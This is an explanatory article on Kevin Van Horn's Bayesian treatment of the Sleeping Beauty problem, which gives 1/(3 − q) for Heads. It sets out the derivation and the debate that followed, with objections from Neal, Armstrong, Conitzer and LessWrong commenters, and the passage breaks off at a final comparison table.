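# "Sleeping Beauty Resolved?": Kevin Van Horn's Bayesian analysis of the Sleeping Beauty problem and the debate it drew

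## The Sleeping Beauty problem and Neal's proposal

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in probability theory and philosophy about what a person should believe when she does not know what day it is. Experimenters wake a volunteer, Beauty, once or twice, depending on the toss of a fair coin, and give her a drug that makes her forget any earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she has to say how probable it is that the coin lands Heads. Halfers think she should answer 1/2, the ordinary chance for a fair coin, while thirders think she should answer 1/3.

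The puzzle became famous through Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). By the time of Winkler's survey *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), it had drawn about a hundred articles, and Winkler judged that the thirders were ahead. In May 2018 Kevin Van Horn offered a different kind of answer in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Building on work by the statistician Radford Neal, he concluded that the probability of Heads is 1/(3 − q), where q is the chance that Beauty's experiences on one day repeat exactly on the other. The answer can therefore range from 1/3 to 1/2, and for an ordinary human it is very slightly above 1/3.

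### The experiment

Van Horn's version has four steps.

1. On Sunday the experimenters explain the whole procedure to Beauty and put her to sleep.
2. On Monday they wake her. Nothing that she observes while awake helps her to work out which day it is. Later that day they put her to sleep again.
3. On Tuesday they toss a fair coin. If it lands Tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday's waking, and then they repeat step 2. If it lands Heads, she sleeps through the day.
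4. On Wednesday they wake her and tell her that the experiment is over.

Beauty wakes during the experiment, on what may be Monday or Tuesday. What probability should she give to Heads?

The coin can be tossed before or after the first waking, because Beauty is woken that first time whether it lands heads or tails. Elga left the timing open when he stated the problem, then argued that it should not affect Beauty's answer.

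The probability at issue is an epistemic probability, a degree of belief determined by the information a reasoner has. Unlike a frequency, it makes sense for an experiment that happens only once. Frequencies do not settle the dispute anyway. *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025) points out that if the experiment is repeated many times and Beauty says "Heads" at every waking, she is right about a third of the times she is asked, but in half of the experiments. Thirders count wakings and halfers count coin tosses, and each side can object that the other is counting the wrong thing.

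### Two answers from the same premise

Elga's own argument does not rely on repetition. It starts from the three situations in which Beauty might find herself on waking:

- H1: the coin lands Heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands Tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands Tails and it is Tuesday.

If the coin lands Heads, she is awake only on Monday, so the probability of H1 is also the probability of Heads.

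Suppose someone told her that the coin lands Tails. She would then know that she was in T1 or T2. The two situations feel exactly alike to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so she should divide her belief evenly between them. Learning "Tails" only rules out H1 and doesn't change the ratio of P(T1) to P(T2), so P(T1) = P(T2) must have held before she heard it.

Suppose instead that she were told it is Monday. H1 and T1 remain, and they differ in how a fair coin will land when the experimenters toss it tomorrow, so her probability for Heads should be 1/2. By the same reasoning as before, P(H1) = P(T1). All three probabilities are then equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

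Elga acknowledged that this is strange. On Sunday Beauty gives Heads 1/2, yet she is certain that on Monday she will give it 1/3, although she expects no new information in between. By "new information" he means evidence that rules out some way the world might have been. He explained the change by saying that her position in time has become relevant to the coin. On waking she gives Heads 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her overall belief is a weighted average of the two. Since she thinks it is Monday with probability 2/3, the average is 1/3. This makes the case a counterexample to the Reflection Principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Roughly, that principle requires someone who is certain of what she will believe tomorrow, and who expects no new information or mental mishap before then, to believe it today.

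The philosopher David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty should still give Heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. As Neal and Van Horn both present his argument, she should give Heads 1/2 on Sunday. She already knows then that she will wake during the experiment whichever way the coin lands, so she learns nothing new by waking and has no reason to change her answer.

Lewis's Beauty assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to H1, T1 and T2. If she is then told that it is Monday, she should condition on this, which means revising her probabilities by Bayes' rule to take account of the new information. Here that amounts to ruling out T2 and rescaling the other two, so the probability of Heads becomes (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. She should therefore be twice as confident of Heads as of Tails, even though the coin is fair and has not been tossed yet. Lewis accepted this consequence, but few others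 have. Winkler describes another group, the "double-halfers", who keep the probability of Heads at 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. They then have to explain why ordinary conditioning fails in her case.

Elga and Lewis both hold that waking gives Beauty no new information about the world. Elga thinks her belief should change anyway, and Lewis disagrees.

### Conditioning on everything

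Neal rejected the premise in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), which addresses anthropic reasoning as well as Sleeping Beauty. Anthropic reasoning concerns what people can infer from their own existence and observations, and two rules dominated the discussion of it.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if randomly selected from some class of observers, called the "reference class". If that class contains only Beauty's wakings during the experiment, SSA alone gives Heads a probability of 1/2, because she is certain to experience such a waking whether the coin lands Heads or Tails.

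The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one should take one's own existence as evidence that there are many observers rather than few. Tails produces twice as many wakings as Heads, so adding SIA to SSA lowers the probability of Heads to 1/3.

Neal thought both SSA and SIA ad hoc, and he objected above all to the reference class. In his test case, the experimenters also wake a companion, the Prince, on both days regardless of the coin. SSA without SIA gives Heads a probability of 2/5 if the reference class contains Beauty's and the Prince's wakings, but very nearly 1/3 if it contains all the wakings of all humans. When SSA and SIA are used together, the choice of class does not affect the answer, provided the class is broad enough. Neal took this as a hint that a simpler principle explained the result.

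Neal proposes full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). An indexical is a word such as "today", "now" or "I", whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. Elga's T1 and T2 differ only in what "today" refers to, and Van Horn later denied that such statements belong in probability theory. Under FNC, a reasoner conditions on every detail of what she remembers and perceives, but states it without indexicals, as the fact that *someone* with exactly these memories exists.

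Conditioning on everything one knows is always safe, because including irrelevant information doesn't change the answer. In ordinary life people leave most of what they know out of a calculation, but only for convenience. In Neal's example, someone forecasting tomorrow's weather would not condition on the name of a kindergarten teacher. Leaving information out is safe only if one has correctly judged it irrelevant, and people judge this poorly in anthropic puzzles.

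### Between 1 and 20 subjects

Neal illustrates the danger with a case that involves no drugs or memory loss. You are one of N subjects in an experiment. You do not know N, but you consider every number from 1 to 20 equally likely. Each subject sits in a separate room, tosses a fair coin three times and writes down the result. You write HTT. What should you now believe about N?

A careless reasoner who avoids indexicals might condition only on the fact that *some* subject recorded HTT. Any one subject fails to record it with probability 7/8, so the chance that at least one of n subjects records it is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, which is 0.125 for one subject and about 0.93 for twenty. Dividing each chance by the sum over all twenty possible values of N gives a posterior (the probability after conditioning) that rises from 0.0093 for N = 1 to 0.0690 for N = 20.

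Neal objects to these numbers for two reasons. First, you had to record some sequence, so it should not matter which one it was. Second, the fact that the experimenters recruited you at all should favour a large experiment more strongly than it does here.

Including indexical information corrects the calculation. If the experimenters drew their n subjects from a pool of M people, the chance that they picked *you* is n/M, and the chance that you then tossed HTT is 1/8 whatever n is. Both M and the 1/8 cancel, so the posterior probability of n subjects is n/(1 + 2 + … + 20) = n/210. It rises from 0.0048 for one subject to 0.0952 for twenty, a ratio of 20 to 1, compared with only about 7 to 1 in the careless calculation.

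You get the same answer without referring to "you" if the description of the person is detailed enough. You know that someone recorded HTT and that this person has your age, hair colour, schooling, taste in music and many other traits. Let ε be the tiny probability that any particular subject matches this description. The probability that a particular subject matches it and tosses HTT is ε/8. With n subjects, the probability that at least one does so is almost exactly nε/8, because the chance of two such people is negligible. The factor ε/8 cancels, leaving n/210.

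The first calculation went wrong because several people could fit the same description. In a group of twenty, we would expect two or three to record HTT, but "at least one" counts them all as a single success, so each extra subject adds less to the probability than the one before. When the description is rare enough to fit at most one person, each extra subject adds the same amount.

### The fly on the wall

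Beauty's case is the same, with days in place of subjects. Neal points out that her experiences on Monday and Tuesday don't have to be identical, as they are in the usual telling. The experimenters only have to keep from her anything that would reveal the day. A fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday. Her heart rate, blood sugar, and thoughts will also differ a little. None of this tells her which day it is, but it makes her total experience at each waking extremely specific.

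Beauty then conditions on the fact that she has, at some time in the experiment, exactly the experiences she is having. These experiences have one chance to occur under Heads and two under Tails. If, for illustration, the chance on any given day is one in a million, independently of the other day, the evidence has probability one in a million under Heads and slightly less than two in a million under Tails. Since Heads and Tails were equally probable beforehand, Tails becomes almost twice as probable as Heads, and the probability of Heads is just above 1/3.

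Neal agrees with Elga's answer and with Lewis's demand that a change of belief should come from new information. By Monday, Beauty has learned that these particular experiences occur, which she did not know on Sunday.

Neal has other arguments for 1/3, one of which returns to the Prince, who is always awake on both days. If he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should give Heads 1/3, since her being awake with him has probability 1/2 under Heads and 1 under Tails. Beauty has the same information, so it is hard to see why she should disagree. Another argument replaces the wakings with children. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with just one of two women, who live in different ports, or with each of them. If the coin lands Heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not yet read. You are his child and know all this,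 but not which city comes first. Your birth had probability 1/2 under Heads and was certain under Tails, so the chance that you are an only child is 1/3. Nobody loses any memories in this case, and Neal argues that the Monday and Tuesday Beauties are in effect "children" of the Beauty who fell asleep on Sunday.

FNC gives the same results as SSA and SIA combined only when exact duplicates are unlikely. Neal stated this assumption explicitly, both for Beauty and for the size of the universe. In his post, Van Horn considers what happens to Beauty's answer without it.

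### Van Horn's two posts

Van Horn had worked on the foundations of probability before he took up the puzzle. His *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003), written at North Dakota State University, is a guide to Cox's theorem. Under this 1946 result, any system for reasoning about plausibility must be equivalent to probability theory if it meets certain conditions of consistency and common sense. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), published while he worked at Adobe, he proved a theorem of his own from four requirements, each of which preserves some feature of ordinary propositional logic. One is that adding irrelevant information to the premises must not change how plausible a conclusion is. From these requirements he derived both the laws of probability and the actual values. In his result, the probability of A given X is the fraction of the truth assignments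 satisfying X that also satisfy A.

In Van Horn's system, a probability depends only on the proposition and the available information. He told LessWrong readers, in the comments on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, his post about the theorem, that epistemic probabilities are properties of the information one has, not of the external world. If Beauty's probability for Heads changes between Sunday and Monday, her information must have changed too, and anyone proposing a solution must be able to say how. This rules out Elga's change of belief without new information. Van Horn told Neal that he had been "a solid halfer" until he read Neal's paper, which gave him the first account he had seen of what Beauty learns.

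Van Horn published *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* on 22 May 2018 and a sequel on identity and betting, *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, on 2 June. The first post criticizes both camps. Van Horn wrote that halfers such as Lewis reason validly but reach the wrong answer because they omit information that looks irrelevant. In his view, Lewis's mistake was to assume that the details of Beauty's experience have no bearing on the coin toss. He argued that thirders other than Neal reason invalidly but get very close to the right answer. They use one probability model for Sunday and Wednesday but build a separate one for the wakings in between, when, according to Van Horn, they should condition the first model on what Beauty has learned.

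The charge against thirders is unfair to Elga on at least one point. Van Horn complained that Elga "declares by fiat" that Beauty's probability for Heads should be 1/2 once she hears that it is Monday, but Elga did give a reason, that the coin is fair and still untossed. Van Horn's own model also yields 1/2 then, because Beauty's experiences are exactly as likely to occur on Monday under Heads as under Tails.

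## How the post derives its answer

### One model for the whole week

Beauty faces the same question on Sunday, during the experiment and on Wednesday. Halfers and thirders agree that she should answer 1/2 on Sunday and Wednesday, and disagree only about her answer during the experiment. On Van Horn's view of probability, that answer can differ from the other two only if her information differs too.

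*Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* turns this into a procedure. You first write down one model, M, with variables that describe the experiment and a joint probability distribution over them. M contains everything Beauty knows on Sunday. She never forgets any of this, so M holds for the whole week. You then state whatever else she knows at the time in question as a proposition and condition M on it.

The simplest M has three variables: whether the coin lands Heads, whether Beauty wakes on Monday (she always does) and whether she wakes on Tuesday (only under Tails). The thirders' separate model for the wakings gives Elga's H1, T1 and T2 a probability of 1/3 each. Conditioning the simple model on evidence can never produce these probabilities, because that model treats Tails as a single possibility in which Beauty wakes on both days. T1 and T2 both describe that possibility, so evidence cannot divide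 its probability between them.

Van Horn's remedy is to keep the one model and put more into it, namely what Beauty experiences after she wakes.

### Adding Beauty's experiences

In the fuller model, each day contains some number of moments that Beauty can tell apart, or none if she sleeps through it. At each moment she remembers a stream of perceptions that began when she woke. Her senses and memory are limited, so only finitely many streams are possible. Van Horn works out what follows for any probability distribution over these streams.

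Let y be the stream that Beauty remembers now. R(y, Mon) is the proposition that at some moment on Monday her remembered stream is y, and R(y, Tue) is the same for Tuesday. The truth of these propositions doesn't depend on who states them or when, unlike that of "today is Monday". Her evidence, E(y), is that R(y, Mon) or R(y, Tue) is true. Because she is experiencing y, she knows that it occurs on Monday, Tuesday or both, but she doesn't know which.

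The derivation needs two more quantities:

- p(y) is the probability that y occurs on a given day on which Beauty is awake. By the terms of the problem, nothing she perceives helps her to infer the day. Van Horn takes this to mean that y is equally probable on Monday under Heads, on Monday under Tails and on Tuesday under Tails.
- q(y) is the probability, given Tails and given that y occurs on Monday, that y occurs on Tuesday too.

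Under Heads she is awake only on Monday, so y has one chance to occur (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(E | Heads) = p

Under Tails it has two chances. Adding them counts the case where y occurs on both days twice, so one copy of that case, which has probability pq, has to come off:

P(E | Tails) = p + p − pq = p(2 − q)

Heads and Tails start at 1/2 each, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(Heads | E) = ½p / [½p + ½p(2 − q)] = 1/(3 − q)

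The p cancels, so the answer depends only on how likely the same morning is to happen twice, not on how rare Beauty's morning is in itself.

Van Horn called the form of the evidence "the crucial point". People usually condition on the value of a known variable, such as the reading on a particular thermometer. Beauty knows a value but not which of two variables has it, and Van Horn suggested that this novelty may be why the problem has proved so hard. The effect disappears without the uncertainty about the day. On Wednesday, for instance, Beauty knows that y was her stream on the *last* day she was awake during the experiment. That day was Monday under Heads and Tuesday under Tails, and y had probability p on either day, so the same model gives Heads a probability of 1/2 again.

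One commenter wondered whether the argument requires every difference between the days to be random, since Beauty will always be a day older on Tuesday. It doesn't, but y must be equally probable on both days. If y were r times as probable on Tuesday as on Monday, the same steps would give Heads a probability of 1/(2 + r − q). For a stream half as likely on Tuesday as on Monday and almost certain not to repeat, the probability of Heads would be about 2/5, because the stream would also be evidence that today is Monday. The puzzle's rules exclude such clues, so r is 1.

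### Every answer from 1/3 to 1/2

Since q is a probability, 1/(3 − q) can't fall below 1/3 or rise above 1/2. Van Horn describes set-ups that reach both ends.

For the lower end, the experimenters keep an urn with one white and one black marble. On Monday they draw one at random and put it on Beauty's nightstand, where she will see it as soon as she wakes. If they wake her on Tuesday, they replace it with the other one. The colour doesn't tell her the day, but because it changes, no experience that includes the marble can occur on both days. So q = 0, and the probability of Heads is exactly 1/3.

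To get the upper end of the range, Van Horn supposes that Beauty is an AI and that the experimenters control everything she perceives. They give her identical inputs on both days, so q = 1 and the answer is 1/2. Here he agrees with the double-halfers rather than Lewis, because in his model the probability of Heads stays at 1/2 if she then learns that it is Monday.

Neal assumes that the two days are independent, which makes q equal to p. In his case, where the stream has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the probability of Heads exceeds 1/3 by about 1/9,000,000.

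A further case shows how the answer can change. Beauty is again an AI, but her only input is a series of random bits, each independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. After n bits, the chance that the other day's series begins with the same bits is 1/2ⁿ.

| Bits received | q | Probability of Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/11 (0.364) |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/23 (0.348) |
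| 10 | 1/1024 | 1024/3071 (0.3334) |

Beauty's probability of heads is 1/2 when she wakes and falls almost to 1/3 within ten bits of input. A human Beauty's probability changes the same way, but faster. A commenter objected that the real paradox concerns the moment of waking, before any input arrives. Van Horn replied that Beauty's probability at that moment is still the prior, 1/2, because she has no new information yet.

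The experimenters can also aim for any value in between. To get an answer of h, they make the two days identical with probability q = 3 − 1/h and different otherwise. For an answer of 3/7, q is 2/3.

Commenting on *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, Neal wrote that the analysis looked correct to him, but that he couldn't vouch for it where p or q is not close to zero. Exact repetition would mean copying the state of Beauty's mind before Monday and restoring it for Tuesday, and quantum states cannot be cloned. He allowed that a practical approximation might exist for an AI, but an AI whose inputs are all controlled by someone else has little reason to believe anything about the outside world. The arithmetic is the same for any q, so I take him to be doubting whether the puzzle still makes sense in such cases.

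The statistician Jessica Cisewski and her co-authors had already argued in *Sleeping Beauty's Credences* (2016) that halfers and thirders reach different answers because they make different modelling assumptions. Like Van Horn, they used standard Bayesian conditioning, with no special rules for beliefs about what day it is. Van Horn's post gives the same general explanation but expresses the disagreement in a single number, q.

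### A change of mind she can see coming

In the comments, a reader called travisrm89 pointed out that in the random-bit case, the AI's probability of heads moves from 1/2 to 2/5 after one bit, whether the bit is 0 or 1. The reader asked why the AI doesn't assign 2/5 before the bit arrives, if it already knows it will end up there.

The question relies on a theorem. If exactly one of several reports will be true, the present probability of Heads must equal the average of its probabilities after each report, weighted by how likely each report is. So if every report would lead to 2/5, Beauty's probability of Heads should be 2/5 now.

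Van Horn replied that Beauty's possible reports are not of this kind. After seeing a 0, her evidence is E(0), the proposition that a 0 occurs on at least one day, and after seeing a 1 it is E(1). Under Tails both can be true, with a 0 on one day and a 1 on the other. The probability of E(0) is 1/2 under Heads and 3/4 under Tails, which averages to 5/8. E(1) has the same probability, so the two probabilities add up to 5/4 instead of 1. Van Horn multiplied this total by 2/5, got 1/2, and concluded that everything was consistent.

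The total of 5/4 is the expected number of different bits that Beauty sees during the experiment. She sees one under Heads, and either one or two, with equal probability, under Tails.

A commenter on the second post then found a mistake in the final step. Adding up the reports this way isn't generally valid when they overlap. It works for Heads only because Beauty sees a single bit under Heads, so E(0) and E(1) can't both be true. For Tails, the same sum gives 5/4 × 3/5 = 3/4 instead of 1/2. The excess of 1/4 is the probability that the coin lands Tails and the two bits differ, which the sum counts twice. Van Horn accepted the correction.

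His main point holds despite this. The theorem applies only when exactly one report can be true, so Beauty's predictable move to 2/5 does not contradict the laws of probability. But the sum meant to show that the probabilities balance shows much less than it seemed to, and travisrm89's question is still fair.

The posteriors do average to the prior when someone outside the experiment decides in advance to ask, "Does a 0 occur on at least one day?" The answer is yes with probability 5/8, which lowers the probability of Heads to 2/5, and no with probability 3/8, which raises it to 2/3. The weighted average is 1/2, as the theorem requires. Beauty, however, never gets a no. If she sees a 0, she conditions on a yes to the question about 0, and if she sees a 1, on a yes to the question about 1. Van Horn and his critics disagree about whether what she learns is equivalent to one of those answers,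 which arithmetic can't settle.

Another commenter suspected that if learning only y predictably lowers the probability of Heads below 1/2, learning only the day might predictably raise it above 1/2 to compensate. However, an AI with no other input stays at 1/2 when it learns that it is Monday and drops to 0 when it learns that it is Tuesday. Since neither day raises the probability of Heads, this comparison makes the imbalance look worse.

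### Armstrong's charge of inconsistency

The researcher Stuart Armstrong turned the objection into a general argument against FNC, Neal's rule of conditioning on everything except indexical information. In *Anthropics* (2019) he supposes that the universe contains, with equal probability, either one copy of you or a large number N of identical copies. The copies never communicate. Each sees and remembers a series of random bits long enough that the number of possible series far exceeds N.

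Before any bits arrive, every copy has had the same experiences. Someone with exactly your memories exists in either universe, so FNC leaves the probability of each at 1/2. Then you see a particular series s, one of k equally likely series. The chance that someone sees s is 1/k in the small universe and almost exactly N/k in the large one, so the odds become N to 1 in favour of the large universe. With N = 100, its probability rises from 1/2 to about 0.99.

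Any other series would have had the same effect. So before the first bit you know that you will soon be almost sure of the large universe, yet under FNC your credence is still 1/2. Armstrong therefore calls the rule inconsistent over time. He notes that once the copies remember many bits, it comes very close to SIA, the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers. SIA favours the large universe from the start.

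Forgetting reverses the process. Suppose the copies forget all but the last bit. The chance that someone remembers the same bit as you is 1/2 in the small universe and practically 1 in the large one. The odds fall to 2 to 1, and your probability for the large universe drops from 0.99 to about 2/3, even though you have forgotten only random bits that had nothing to do with how many copies exist. The same happens to Van Horn's Beauty, because y is the stream she *remembers*. As she forgets the details of her morning, what she still remembers is more likely to be repeated on the other day, so q rises and the probability of Heads moves back towards 1/2.

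Armstrong had given a more extreme example in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (2018), about a month after Van Horn's first post. In it, a coin toss determines how many copies of you exist, and both possible numbers are huge. To use smaller numbers, suppose Heads produces about a thousand copies and Tails about a billion, and each copy sees ten random bits a minute. For most of the first minute, there are so few possible streams of bits that someone almost certainly shares yours in either case, so the odds stay near even. After two minutes there are about a million possible streams. Someone among a billion copies is still almost certain to share yours, but the chance among a thousand copies is only about one in a thousand, so the odds favour Tails by about a thousand to one. The odds keep rising until they settle near a million to one, the ratio of the two populations, and you could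 have predicted this whole shift at the outset.

Van Horn's reply to travisrm89 also applies to these cases. In a universe with many copies, "someone sees s" and "someone sees t" can both be true, so the theorem about averages doesn't apply. But Armstrong can appeal to something weaker than the theorem. He wrote in the comments on his 2018 post that knowing you will hold different odds in a minute "destroys" probability "as a coherent formalisation of beliefs". If the later belief is better informed, it is hard to justify the earlier one.

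One commenter on that post accepted this. He argued that you can coherently expect to believe something else later, for instance if you know that someone is going to brainwash you. He added that your later self has the same priors but different evidence, which is enough to justify a different conclusion. The brainwashing example seems weak to me, because brainwashing gives you no reason to trust the later belief, whereas FNC implies that the later belief is correct. The point about evidence is closer to what Van Horn needs. Under FNC, learning which series you see gives you evidence about the number of copies, but knowing that you will see *some* series does not.

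One reader of the 2019 post thought that Armstrong had merely restated the ordinary Sleeping Beauty paradox, which is not peculiar to FNC, and that the probabilities before and after the bits might be answers to slightly different questions. The response was that, unlike Beauty, these copies undergo no amnesia or duplication between making the prediction and receiving the evidence. Another reader asked whether the effect of forgetting might be desirable rather than a flaw. A third thought FNC was broken in other ways too. He compared it to using the probabilities that would apply if you had committed in advance to guess only if you saw one chosen series, even though you made no such commitment.

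Armstrong did not think switching to another rule would help. In his 2018 post, he finds predictable changes of belief under SIA too. Suppose a person is duplicated immediately if the coin lands Tails and one minute later if it lands Heads. Under SIA, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of Tails during that minute and even afterwards, although everyone knew the schedule from the beginning.

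## The dispute over what Beauty learns on waking

If Beauty conditions on E(y), the proposition that her stream of experiences y occurs on at least one day, her probability of heads is 1/(3 − q). Hardly anyone disputed Van Horn's arithmetic, but his critics asked why she should describe her evidence as E(y) when she could simply say that she is having these experiences today.

### Why Van Horn rules out "today"

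Van Horn derives probability theory from classical propositional logic, so he applies it only to statements that are either true or false for the whole problem. "The coin lands Heads" qualifies because if it is true on Wednesday, it was already true on Sunday, even though nobody knew it then. "Today is Monday" is false on Sunday, true on Monday and false again on Tuesday. Logicians call it a predicate, which becomes a proposition once someone specifies a time.

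Elga's T1 and T2 also depend on "today", since without it both are true whenever the coin lands Tails. Philosophers who treat them as rival possibilities use "centred worlds", possible worlds with one person and one time marked. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* objects that these philosophers would first need a logic for centred statements, and then a new probability theory built on it. Van Horn doubts that anyone needs either, because formulas in physics state the time explicitly and have no "now".

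Van Horn allows "today" if Beauty can replace it with a description that fits only one day. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* gives the example of the day on which Julius Caesar first sipped wine, which is a definite day even though nobody knows the date. In the marble set-up, "the day with the black marble" also fits only one day, so Van Horn accepts the usual thirder reasoning there. An AI with identical inputs on both days has no such description. In general, Beauty's best description is "the day on which I experience y", and q is the probability that it fits both days. She can therefore assert only that y occurs on Monday or on Tuesday.

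The commenter Dacyn saw no reason why "today" couldn't be an ordinary term in classical logic, because a shift in meaning does harm only in the middle of an argument, and Beauty can finish her reasoning well before midnight. Dacyn added that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, every statement about the physical world depends on which branch of the universe the speaker is in, and a logic that couldn't handle this would be of little use. Van Horn answered that the problem covers several days, and that a proposition in it should mean the same thing on any of them, whether Beauty or an experimenter states it. Dacyn concluded that they disagreed about whether a truth value must stay fixed for the entire set-up or only while someone reasons about it.

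Another commenter thought Van Horn had the order backwards, since nobody observes absolute dates and people infer "Monday" from "now". In the commenter's example, the experimenters give Beauty a cookie after Monday's question and ice cream after Tuesday's, and she can surely wonder whether she will get a cookie in five minutes. This objection is hard to dismiss, because Van Horn's method also starts from "now". Beauty picks out y from all the streams she might have had because it is the one she remembers at present.

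### Jeff Jo's coins and the four Beauties

The commenter Jeff Jo tried to reach exactly 1/3 without mentioning days. In his version, the experimenters toss a quarter and a nickel after Beauty falls asleep. On Monday they wake her unless both coins show heads. That night they turn the nickel over and use the usual drug to erase any memory of Monday. On Tuesday they apply the same rule. She wakes once if the quarter landed heads and twice if it landed tails, as in the original problem.

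When Beauty wakes, the experimenters ask her for the probability that the quarter shows heads. Before they looked at the two coins, all four arrangements of heads and tails were equally likely. She is awake, so they didn't find two heads. The quarter shows heads in only one of the three remaining arrangements, so the answer is 1/3.

Van Horn found the argument interesting and asked whether he could cite it, but he objected that it still implicitly relied on "today", because the nickel's position changes overnight. He held that a legitimate description has to give the nickel's position on each day. With the quarter listed first, then the nickel on Monday and on Tuesday, the possibilities are HHT, HTH, THT and TTH. Beauty wakes at least once in all four, so waking rules out none of them. The probability of heads stays at 1/2 until her experiences give her a label for the day, and after that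 the usual formula applies.

Jeff Jo also proposed using four Beauties and a single coin. Each woman sleeps through a different combination of coin face and day: Heads and Monday, Heads and Tuesday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. Three of them are therefore awake on each day, and exactly one of those three will wake only once during the experiment. Each of the three must give the probability that she is that one. Whether she wakes only once doesn't change from day to day, and nothing makes any of the three more likely than the others to be the one who does, so each should say 1/3. The woman who sleeps through Tuesday after Heads is in exactly the same position as the original Beauty.

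Van Horn said the four-woman version only "camouflaged" the indexical. Over the whole experiment, two of the women wake once and two wake twice, while the one-in-three figure applies to the women who are awake *today*. Neal found the four-woman argument persuasive but wasn't sure why Jeff Jo did. If the women have no experiences apart from being awake, it is unclear that there are three people to count, just as an AI running in perfect step on three computers might be three AIs or only one.

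Van Horn did accept "today" in another of the examples put to him. The experimenters roll a die and wake Beauty once, on one of six days. She should assign a probability of 1/6 to today being Wednesday. Here "the day on which Beauty experiences y" can refer to only one day, so it can replace "today" without loss of meaning.

### Two sons and three bits

Even if Van Horn is right to exclude "today", it doesn't follow that "y occurs at least once" should replace it. In a June 2018 reply on LessWrong, one critic accepted the calculation but thought it answered a different question from the one posed.

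The critic compared Beauty's evidence to an old puzzle that also appears in the comments on *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*. A man has two sons, and at least one was born on a Tuesday. How probable is it that both were born on the same day of the week? Of the 49 equally likely pairs of days, 13 include a Tuesday, and in one of these both days are Tuesdays. The usual answer is therefore 1/13, compared with 1/7 without the information about Tuesday. Naming any other day would also give 1/13. But if we pick one of the sons at random and ask him his day of birth, and he says Tuesday, the answer is 1/7, because we learn nothing about his brother. The critic argued that Beauty is in this second situation because she learns what happens on one of her waking days, picked at random.

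Neal replied that even the first puzzle has no answer until we know how we came to get the information. The answer is 1/7 if the informant was always going to mention the day of the week on which one son was born, choosing at random if the sons' days differed. It is 1/13 only if the informant had decided in advance to say whether either son was born on a Tuesday.

The critic then added memory loss. You meet one son on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and forget the first meeting before the second. The boy in front of you says that he was born on a Tuesday. Neal and the critic agreed that the probability that both sons were born on a Tuesday is now 1/7, and Neal's method gives that answer. The meeting has countless other details, such as where the dust lies on the mirror. If both sons were born on a Tuesday, there are two chances for a meeting with exactly these details and that reply. In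 each of the 12 cases where only one son was born on a Tuesday, there is one chance. The probability is therefore 2/(2 + 12), or 1/7.

The critic's other example is the random-bit case after three bits, when Beauty has seen 111. That sequence occurs at least once with probability 1/8 under Heads and 15/64 under Tails, which gives Heads a probability of 8/23. The critic said that these are the right odds for someone who decided on Sunday to guess only after seeing 111. For someone who decided to guess after either 000 or 001, the probabilities would be 1/4 under Heads and 7/16 under Tails, which gives Heads 4/11. Someone who decided to guess whatever happened would give Heads 1/2. Beauty made no such decision, so the critic asked why she should use the odds for 111.

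Van Horn answered that Beauty must use everything she knows, and that conditioning on less is cherry-picking. This explains the 4/11, because someone who treats 000 and 001 alike is ignoring the last bit, and his formula gives 4/11 after two bits. But the critic's alternative uses all three bits. If Beauty learns that *a randomly chosen waking* shows 111, the probability of that is 1/8 under both Heads and Tails, so her answer remains 1/2.

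The rule of using all the evidence doesn't settle which of these two descriptions of the evidence is right. Van Horn rejected the critic's description because it describes a different experiment, in which Beauty wakes on only one randomly chosen day, and because it brings "today" back in. His case therefore still depends on the argument about indexicals. Neal's advice about the two sons, to ask how the information reached us, doesn't help Van Horn much either, because he and the critic disagree about how Beauty comes to learn y.

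### Conitzer's matching coins

In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) devised a case in which "at least once" gives a plainly wrong answer. He was arguing against a rule that some halfers use, in which Beauty discards the possible worlds that her evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A commenter on *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* pointed out that the case also seems to count against Neal and Van Horn.

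The experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on Monday and show her the first coin, then wake her on Tuesday, with the usual memory loss, and show her the second. She can't tell the coins apart. She wakes and sees heads. How probable is it that the two coins match?

Beauty should give a probability of 1/2 that the coins match, because seeing one fair coin gives her no information about the other. But if her evidence is "I see heads at least once", it rules out only the case where both coins land tails. Three equally likely cases remain, and the coins match in one of them, so her answer is 1/3. Seeing tails would also have led her to 1/3, so she could have predicted on Sunday that her answer would change. If the experimenters then tell her what day it is, she returns to 1/2, whichever day they name. Conitzer considered this last shift perhaps the worst, since Beauty forgets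 nothing between the two answers.

Neal replied that Beauty's evidence always includes more than "heads", such as an itchy nose or a buzzing light in the room. Let p be the probability that the rest of her experience occurs on a given day, and q the probability that it is repeated on the other day. For each pair of results, the table shows the probability of the evidence under each of the two descriptions.

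| Coins | "Heads at least once" | "Heads with these details at least once" |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 1 | p(2 − q) |
| HT | 1 | p |
| TH | 1 | p |
| TT | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of a match | 1/3 | (2 − q)/(4 − q) |

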